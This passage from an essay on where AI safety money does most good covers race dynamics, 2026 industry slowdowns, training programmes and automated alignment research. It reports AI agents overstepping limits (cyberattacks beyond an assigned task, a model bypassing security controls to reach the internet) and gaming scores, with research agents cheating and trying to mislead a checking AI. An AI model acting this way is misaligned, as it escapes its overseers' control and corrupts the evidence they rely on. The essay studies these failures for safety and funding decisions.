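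Grace built a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability, and half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who works only on safety is certain to lose the race. That player still does best by working only on safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than the lost chance of winning. She doesn't claim that the figures are realistic, but the example shows that a rival's decision to race isn't enough reason to race too, if the rival will use the safety results.

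The size of the American lead also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, a lead of one or two years. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. The post estimates that such rules add about 1% to the cost of training a model and that the next round of proposals might add another 1%, which together would reduce America's advantage from tenfold to 9.8-fold. Selling advanced chips to China would reduce it to about twofold.

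This defence of those laws is convincing because they hardly slow anything down. A two-year halt binding only American companies, however, could use up the entire lead. According to the blog, most people who want a pause want China to join it. The objection about rivals is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one country than against light regulation or a mutual halt that each side can verify.

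In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for a slower pace. His reasons against a pause were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, the real disagreement is about whether Anthropic can make AI safe. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can.

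A company that slows down for safety can lose ground to other American developers sooner than to Chinese ones. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that competing American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead, but almost half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

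Competition law may treat an agreement among companies to slow down as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes what each company has proposed, and UA.News' Chinese edition adds that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Governments could help without a treaty by permitting such agreements or imposing the same limits on every company.

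International agreement would be much harder. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be more difficult than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside a data centre what its computers are doing. However, large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten points out that location tags on these chips would help governments monitor a future pause and catch smugglers in the meantime.

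Fear of offending the whole AI profession is no longer a good reason to stay silent about slowing AI down. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who feared that a push for regulation would fail and would turn AI researchers against the safety community. She replied that many of those researchers already thought AI was dangerous, and that they probably didn't want to destroy the world. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have since joined the call for a possible slowdown, though some engineers surely do resent the campaigners.

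### If governance only buys time

Participants in a forum exchange about MIRI's old plan to build Friendly AI debated whether research should come first even if slowing AI down works. One argued that even close to the best case, governance can only delay AI, not stop it forever. The participant concluded that the lasting solution must be technical and that researchers should work towards it as fast as they can.

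The other participant denied that this made building a Friendly AI "plan A", the plan that deserves the most resources. In their view, OpenAI had made the same mistake when it drifted from making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone to being the company that builds it. The first participant replied that the race was a cooperative effort to solve alignment quickly, not a contest to beat anyone, and agreed that people should invest in both governance and research because each has diminishing returns.

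By the end, they disagreed less about what people should do than about which activity should get the most funding. Even if the last step must be technical, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. A patient may need a surgeon, but if she is likely to die on the way to hospital, the next dollar should go to the ambulance service. In the delay model, a 1% increase in the time available does as much good as a 1% increase in the rate of research, so the better buy is whichever increase costs less.

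The claim may also be wrong. Grace's version of slowing down allows for permanently giving up systems that are dangerous by nature, much as countries might choose never to clone people. But every future government would have to maintain that restraint, so most supporters of a pause still need somebody to do the research.

### How far companies and governments went in 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. According to the Indian Express, his two reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. He feared that within six to 12 months, more capable agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of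 billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, they would seek agreement with authoritarian states, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the plan and promised to give evaluators access too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but wouldn't stop a company from using the withheld model to build a stronger one.

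Governments were much less enthusiastic. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese response called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, said the aim was to preserve American dominance. Amodei had paired cooperation on safety with restrictions on chips, so China had reason to distrust the proposal. A campaigner who wants a mutual halt may have to choose between cooperation and chip restrictions, or at least offer China something in return.

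Yet both governments soon accepted smaller measures. The White House set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, and its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged American companies to take steps similar to Amodei's first. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI, but they may make a later agreement easier, because governments that have exchanged accident reports have some idea of how far they can trust each other's reports.

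Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, but that smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained leading model for research to make later models more capable. The newly public company's shares rose 15.9% that day. The rise may have had other causes, but investors clearly didn't see the delay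 as a disaster.

The delay is small compared with the speedup it is meant to offset. WPXI reports that in the same month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If this cut the time before dangerous AI from four years to two, the chance that safety research succeeds first would fall from 18% to under 10% at h = 0.05. Even if every company delayed by six weeks, that would restore only half a percentage point.

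Amodei therefore wants laws that go further. They would let government agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a dangerous model, and would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Companies would raise the limits as safety improved. OpenAI suggests measuring ability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Diario TI notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI's chief scientist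 has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and a shared limit is of little use if each company measures ability differently.

Mowshowitz doubts that even Amodei's plan would be strict enough. He thinks a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little, and says Anthropic has already shown that it will write one document for California's law and another to guide its own conduct. He also says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A donor could fund work on precise rules about what evaluators may see and publish, which would cost far less than a mass campaign.

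### Was it advocacy or accidents?

A donor needs to know how much of this came from advocacy. The evidence is best for the state laws. Astral Codex Ten was already discussing SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, so the cyberattacks of summer 2026 can't have led to either law. The blog describes SB 53 as inspired by safety concerns, which suggests that people worried about AI can win modest rules without a disaster. But this evidence doesn't show how much difference any particular charity made.

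Accidents explain more of what happened in September. OpenAI's pause followed a security failure, and Amodei said the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI progress changed his mind. WPXI reports that watchdogs had for years urged the industry to slow down, but that the pressure grew when models appeared to evade human instructions. Coxon's resignation, which drew a large audience that month, was a kind of advocacy, but it came from an Anthropic employee, not a funded campaign.

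Anthropic's November delay doesn't fit either explanation well. Amodei says no particular incident caused it. He may have acted out of conviction or to make his case for legislation more credible, and the company also had commercial reasons to look responsible. An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

The same accident might also have had less effect if nobody had spent 20 years explaining why such accidents would matter. Amodei was discussing AI risk with MIRI in 2013, long before any AI agent attacked a company. People who already fear loss of control may see a runaway agent as a warning, while others see only a software fault. If so, accidents determined when companies acted, and earlier advocacy helped shape how they understood the problem.

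If accidents create the opportunities, donors should fund preparation in advance. A draft law, a tested method of tracking chips or a team of trained inspectors would be more useful in the week after an accident than a campaign that starts then. Bourgon argued in 2024 that policy work could lay the groundwork for action after a major but survivable disaster. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments tend to overreact after a catastrophe, so modest rules that make a catastrophe less likely could also spare the industry much heavier regulation.

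The delay model gives a rough dollar value for a campaign to slow AI down. Suppose safety research receives $500 million a year, its success rate rises in proportion to its funding, and five years remain at h = 0.05. A campaign with a 1% chance of winning a two-year delay then does as much good as raising the success rate by 0.4% over those five years, which would cost $10 million. If doubling the research budget would raise the success rate by only 50%, the same increase would cost $20 million. MIRI plans to spend $8 million in 2026, or $40 million over five years at that rate, so its work would need a 2–4% chance of winning the delay to match research per dollar.

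That chance must exclude any delay that accidents would have caused anyway. The largest companies have so far delayed their work by only weeks, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a limit on speed, so a two-year delay would need far more political support than anything achieved in 2026 did. But a supporter only has to believe that the campaign raises the probability of success by a few percentage points, even if success remains unlikely.

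## Should money go to better researchers before it goes to research?

A delay helps only if capable people use the extra time. A donor might therefore pay for better researchers first, by training more people, enhancing or copying human minds, or getting AI systems to do the research. All three take money from research that could start today, and they are useful only if the new researchers have time to work before dangerous AI arrives.

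### How timing decides

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work are worth more early and which are worth more late. His argument for waiting was that we are nearsighted about which work will prove useful. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

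Other work gains from an early start. The sooner a movement finds out that it is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort it saves. A degree or a better-run organisation brings benefits for longer if it comes early. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, because some recruits bring in others. Ord thought an extra hour of recruiting could well produce 100 hours of later work. He warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

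He was least sure about serial depth, his term for the number of research stages that must happen in sequence. Deep research may need many such stages, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. That is a reason to begin some research early, though the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

Ord advised spending about a decade mainly on finding the right course, improving skills and recruiting, then doing more of the specific research. His advice relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. By that estimate, almost half the time has now passed, so his reasoning favours direct research more than it did in 2014. Researchers also now have capable systems to study, so they can better judge which work will be useful.

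An example shows how much the arrival date matters. Suppose a dollar spent on research produces a dollar's worth of research at once, while a dollar spent on training produces nothing for two years and then 25 cents' worth of research every year. Training catches up after six years. The table applies this example to several arrival dates, counting from late 2026.

| When AI arrives | Years left | Research from a dollar of training |
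|---|---|---|
| 2029 (invented, for someone who expects AI very soon) | 3 | $0.25 |
| 2032 (median of MIRI's researchers in 2023) | 6 | $1.00 |
| 2038 (mean of the same answers) | 11.5 | $2.40 |
| 2040 (median in the survey Ord used) | 14 | $3.00 |
| 2050 (median of the leading AI researchers in that survey) | 24 | $5.50 |

The forecasts don't all define AI the same way, and neither survey is recent. But there is real disagreement, even among colleagues. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, most of MIRI's researchers expected AI as capable as people within ten years, but one expected it to take 52 years.

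Much of the current disagreement is about whether AI systems will soon take over AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that many forecasts of explosive progress depend on this. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. The more a reader expects such savings to grow, the higher the rows of the table that apply.

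### Preparing for the early case

A donor who is unsure when AI will arrive might average the possible results. If four years and 16 years are equally likely, a dollar spent on training yields either 50 cents or $3.50 worth of research. The average is $2, which looks twice as good as direct research.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason not to average in this way. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If AI comes soon, people will have spent less on safety by then, so each extra dollar of research is worth more.

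Suppose total spending would be ten times as large if AI took 16 years. Let a dollar of research have a value of 1 in the early case and 0.1 in the late one. Direct research is then worth (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55, and training is worth (0.5 × 1 + 3.5 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.425. Direct research is worth more, although training produces twice as much research on average. If total spending would be only four times as large, training is worth 10% more than direct research.

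Cotton-Barratt used the same idea to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that:

value of early-case work ÷ value of late-case work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total resources in the late case ÷ total resources in the early case)

Relevance accounts for nearsightedness, meaning that people can see more clearly what an early AI will need than what a later one will. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though the typical respondent thought that case much less likely.

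The result is fragile, because Cotton-Barratt had eight estimates of the first ratio and only five of each of the others. The lowest answers multiply to about 0.1 and the highest to about 150. He also tried a second model, in which work on each case attracts more work and keeps growing exponentially. In that model, late-case work was 1.5 times as valuable. Neither model gives either case an advantage of several orders of magnitude, and he concluded that work on the late case is useful mainly for attracting more attention and effort.

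Research that would help if AI arrived in 2030 has to happen now. Donors should judge a training programme mostly on how much it would help if AI arrived late enough for the training to work. In that case, its graduates would be a small part of a much larger field.

### What does training buy?

MIRI spent its early years building communities, and many organisations now run courses and fellowships to bring people into safety research. The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, built some of the most explicit models of the value of such programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies these models to four kinds of programme, including an undergraduate course on machine-learning safety and a student group at a leading university. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years and counts only technical safety research, so a graduate who goes into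 policy adds nothing to the estimated benefit.

The center also modelled programmes for people who already do research. The results tentatively suggest that these programmes compare well with directly paying a talented scientist for a year, or a doctoral student for five, to study trojans, which are hidden faults in an AI model that a particular input triggers. The center intends its modelling to support decisions, not to make them.

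In the center's models, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed. Even someone who did a standard year of research every year forever would therefore produce only 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 discounted years. One rough estimate on a forum is that each new researcher produces ten discounted years and takes $30,000 of field-building to recruit, which works out to 333 years per million dollars. At a 20% discount, the typical recruit would have to be at least twice as productive as the standard researcher to produce that much.

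The same discount reverses the result of the earlier example. A dollar spent on training that yields 25 cents a year after a two-year wait is worth at most 0.25 × 0.64 × 5 = 80 cents, however long the researcher works. At a 10% discount it is worth about $2. The break-even point is about 17%, so the choice between training and research depends on small differences in a discount rate that nobody can measure.

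The records of individual programmes look impressive. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reports that 446 fellows have taken part in four years and helped write more than 150 papers. About 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded a company or research group in the field. In an earlier MATS survey, one respondent said Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. But only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better.

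These figures show what alumni did afterwards, but a donor needs to know what they would have done otherwise. MATS selects people who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them might have found another way in. Its 2026 summer programme offers each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so 100 fellows would cost $2.7 million before housing, travel and staff. If 80 of them then work in the field, the cost is about $34,000 per researcher. If 70 of the 80 would have done so anyway, the programme has added ten researchers at $270,000 each.

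*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found very little evidence on this. Chris Clay had assembled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and, in January 2024, asked for someone to find out what proportion would have entered the field without a fellowship. The audit found no sign that anyone has done so. MATS's alumni survey had a 46% response rate and no comparison group, and it combined "possibly" and "probably" into one category when reporting the programme's effect.

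The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. This suggests that some of the stipend money didn't affect whether people took part, and people that determined are the most likely to have entered the field without MATS. But the 30% doesn't measure how many would have done so, because participants without a stipend would still have had the program's mentors and contacts.

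A funder could get a much better answer by using a lottery for borderline applicants. Suppose 40 people are about equally qualified for the last 20 places, and the programme picks 20 of them at random. If 14 of those admitted and ten of those turned away are doing safety research three years later, the programme has added four researchers. Counting only alumni would have given 14. One year's numbers would be too small to trust, but several programmes could combine their results. The main added cost would be keeping in touch with rejected applicants.

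Even a lottery would miss some effects. One new organisation may matter more than dozens of ordinary careers, and alumni who join AI companies may end up making AI more powerful. A lottery also wouldn't test cheaper ways to bring people in, such as personal encouragement. A capacity builder who commented on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* noticed that people in its case studies had often changed direction because somebody encouraged them to work on something specific.

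### Copying a researcher's mind

Whole-brain emulation would copy good researchers instead of training new ones. Shulman argued that it might give people enough time to solve even an extremely hard safety problem. Emulations could make possible a single authority strong enough to control how fast AI develops everywhere. That authority could spend billions of years, as the emulations experience them, designing a safe AI. Shulman thought this might be the most likely route to a good outcome if safe AI is far harder to build than AI in general, or if nobody can learn to build one without learning to build the other.

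The critic who complained in 2010 that Friendly AI had no research path thought it more promising to emulate a trusted, highly intelligent person. The emulation would begin with human values, so nobody would have to express them in code.

Speeding up a brain emulation would help more than running many copies of it. An emulation that thinks a million times faster than a person gets through a million years of thought in one year. A thousand such copies would do a billion years of work in that year, but no single line of thought could run longer than a million years. That limit matters if solving the problem takes a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Experiments on physical equipment wouldn't speed up.

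Shulman's argument depends on the controlling authority at least as much as on the emulations. If any company can run emulations, some will use them to develop more powerful AI. If safety research and AI development both become 1,000 times faster, safety researchers gain no advantage.

Emulation also looks likely to arrive too late. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave, including many of their chemical signals. Scientists have used the fly's diagram to model some simple responses, such as its reaction to sugar, but faithfully copying a person would be a far larger task. If emulation takes 30 years, and there is again a 5% chance each year that the outcome of AI is decided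 first, it has a 21% chance of arriving in time.

Brain research could even bring dangerous AI closer. Scans may reveal how brains learn from so few examples long before anybody can copy a whole person. A company could then build that method into an AI without copying any of the values that make an emulation attractive. MIRI worried about the same kind of capability leakage from its own research, and a donor to emulation would have to accept this risk for decades before any safety work began.

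### Making people more intelligent first

Soares and Yudkowsky would leave alignment to people with enhanced minds. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, working on enhancement or emulation is far less risky than building AI from scratch and could bring many of the near-term benefits of aligned AI.

Most ways of producing better researchers are slow. If parents could choose embryos for high intelligence today, the first of these children would be about five years old in 2032, when the typical MIRI researcher expected AI as capable as people. They would start doing research around 2050. A drug or implant that worked on adults would act much sooner, but nobody has one that turns an ordinary scientist into an exceptional one.

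Enhancement therefore needs a long halt to AI development, and the model from the last section shows how closely each depends on the other. Suppose ordinary researchers solve alignment at a rate of 0.001 a year, and enhanced researchers take over after 25 years at a rate of 0.05 a year.

| Plan | Chance of solving alignment in time |
|---|---|
| No halt, AI in 5 years | 0.5% |
| 30-year halt, no enhancement | 3% |
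| 30-year halt, enhanced researchers for the last 5 years | 24% |

If these rates are right, enhancement is worth almost nothing without the halt, and it provides most of the halt's value. Both are unlikely, and a donor who funds either one is relying on the other happening too.

Enhancement looks necessary because the assumed rate for ordinary researchers is low. The commenter who compared alignment researchers to the physicists looking for the ether thought that unenhanced people might solve the problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner. If ordinary researchers work at a rate of 0.05 per year, a 30-year halt alone gives them a 78% chance of solving it. Enhancement would still help, but funders would not need to wait for it before supporting research.

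### AI systems as safety researchers

Unlike people, AI systems don't take 25 years to mature, and companies are improving them anyway. Anthropic's researchers have tested how much safety research these systems can already do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

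In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safety training).

For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agent then shared the score with the other four and began again.

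The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A second AI checked their code before each attempt. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and training raises this to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero overall, so the agents had to improve on every test.

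In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the faults when tested with Petri, which runs a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

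### How good was the comparison with people?

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers averaged two and a half years in the field, had each written a paper on at least one of the faults, and had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven faults that the researchers worked on, the agents' best method did better than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours.

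The comparison favored the agents, because the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Part of the agents' lead is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20% on average. It also reports that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a fairer guide to what a good researcher can do.

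Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. They suggest that people design the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips it trains models on, and they paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, which would pay one person for less than seven hours.

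For this kind of search, training more people would be a poor investment. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help either, in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. But the agents relied heavily on published human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Human research that looks slow now may therefore be what makes such agents useful later.

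In the most striking result, a weaker AI trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on Petri, and the final result was also a Petri score. The similar results show that Sonnet could improve what Petri measures, but not that the two models are equally safe.

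Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the AI that checked their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method. The agents often described the cheating in their written reasoning, which made it easier to catch, so a model that hid its cheating might be harder to detect.

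Chen and colleagues list other limits. The tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and nobody checked whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. The agents also had no test score to improve when a fault was too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Those may be the faults that matter most in an AI able to escape human control.

### A question with no score

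Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that has no score to raise. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI, and a further budget for experiments.

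The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who had predicted whether the agents could manage this, nine had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The research was poor. The human reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had sensible ideas at first but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

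Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

Together, the two studies show that agents can already search for solutions faster and more cheaply than people when people supply a reliable test, but that they still fail when the task requires deciding what counts as a solution. For a donor, this makes it more worthwhile to train students to design tests and recognise bad research, because the agents lack those skills. Students trained to run standard experiments would have to compete with a $4-an-hour agent.

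### Who checks the AI's work?

Some researchers hope to give AI systems a growing share of alignment research until the systems do nearly all of it. The plan is circular, because people can't rely on an AI's research until they know the AI is trustworthy, and that research is how they are supposed to find out.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) argue that automating alignment research could fail even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. They consider a series of AI systems in which each helps to establish that the next is safe. Some of that work is easy to check, such as whether a program runs. Other parts require judgements that people regularly get wrong, such as whether an AI that behaves well in a test will also behave well in a situation that nobody can safely try.

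An AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that people approve of. Where people judge badly, the remaining mistakes will be the ones they are least likely to notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers won't know to look for them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in Friendly AI research the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous AI already in use.

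Combining the evidence is difficult too. Suppose ten studies all find that a new AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share an assumption, so a thousand of them may add little to the first ten.

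The errors can also build up from one system to the next. If each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests a partial way out of this circle, which is to use AI first for experimental work that improves people's ability to evaluate AI, such as finding better ways to detect scheming. People can check many of these results without trusting the system that produced them, then use the improved methods to check harder work. The problem remains for any task that nobody knows how to check. Bowkis and colleagues think the leading proposals, including debate between AI systems, may not solve the problem of evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

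AI may speed up the development of powerful systems more than it speeds up safety research, because safety is harder to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that developers can often try an idea for a more powerful AI, see whether it works and adjust. But the most direct test of whether an AI would seize power is to give it the chance, which nobody can safely do.

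If AI development has five years left and safety research succeeds at a rate of 5% a year, safety research has a 22% chance of finishing in time. If AI makes both three times faster, the chance is still 22%. It falls to 15% if development becomes three times faster and safety research only twice as fast, and rises to 31% if the reverse happens. A donor who hopes that AI will do most of the safety research should therefore pay now for methods of checking that research, since people will need them before they can safely use the extra speed.

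## How much does the next dollar buy, and where is money short?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the world spent only $1–2 million a year on Friendly AI research in 2010. If so, a donor with another million could have funded roughly half of the work. In 2026, a million dollars is about 0.05% of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety. It surely does less good now than it did then, but how much less depends partly on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows.

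### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt used his logarithmic rule to compare early and late AI. The rule is meant for problems that people have to solve only once and whose cost they can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He assumes that each problem stays completely unsolved until spending reaches some threshold, and is then completely solved.

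Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between a lowest plausible cost, a, and a highest plausible cost, b, and is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between them. After people have spent x in total:

chance of success = ln(x ÷ a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a)

If aligning advanced AI could cost anything from $10 million to $1 trillion, the range covers five factors of ten, each with a 20% chance of containing the true cost. Each doubling of total spending then adds 6 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $20 million to $40 million or from $500 million to $1 billion. An extra dollar therefore adds less to the chance of success as the total grows.

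| Total spent so far | Chance of success by then | Gain from the next $1 million | Gain if the problem is known to be unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 6% | 0.42 points | 0.45 points |
| $500 million | 34% | 0.017 points | 0.026 points |
| $5 billion | 54% | 0.0017 points | 0.0038 points |

The third column shows the estimate someone would have made before any work began. The last column accounts for the money spent so far not having produced a solution, which rules out the cheapest possibilities and makes each remaining one more likely. This makes the next million somewhat more valuable, but after $500 million has been spent, it is still worth only about a seventeenth as much as it was after $20 million.

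The size of these gains depends heavily on the choice of a and b. If the highest plausible cost were $1 billion, each doubling would add 15 points instead of 6. But in the third column, a million dollars is worth 25 times as much at $20 million as at $500 million for any range that includes both totals. A donor who is fairly unsure about the range can therefore still conclude that a crowded problem offers much less per dollar than it used to.

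The formula can mislead when people know something about the cost. For example, the second million dollars spent on vaccinating the whole world against a new disease would almost certainly not finish the job, because the doses alone cost billions. Returns would rise with spending for a while, as they may for a political campaign. Cotton-Barratt also gives the opposite case, in which people already know a slow method that would certainly work at a high price. The chance of success then jumps when spending reaches that price.

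The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that aligning a superintelligence is impossible should multiply the probabilities in the second and third columns by 0.6. A donor also can't safely estimate the remaining cost from progress on smaller questions, because one of those questions may contain nearly all the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt notes.

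Money may also be worth more when it funds a new approach rather than an old one. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone who solves a problem by brainstorming approaches. If ten alignment teams all rely on the same doubtful assumption, funding an eleventh that doesn't could be worth more than you would expect from total spending.

Cotton-Barratt has extended his approach from single problems to whole fields. Falling returns are plausible there for a simpler reason: researchers tend to solve the cheap problems first.

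### When one route needs another

A technical solution reduces the risk only if the people who build advanced AI use it. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of finding a solution, and companies have a 50% chance of adopting it if it is found. The chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

Raising the chance of a solution from 20% to 21% raises the chance that one is found and adopted from 10% to 10.5% (0.21 × 0.5). Raising the chance of adoption from 50% to 51% raises it from 10% to 10.2% (0.2 × 0.51). In this example, research reduces risk more per dollar unless a one-point increase in the chance of a solution costs more than two and a half times as much as a one-point increase in the chance of adoption.

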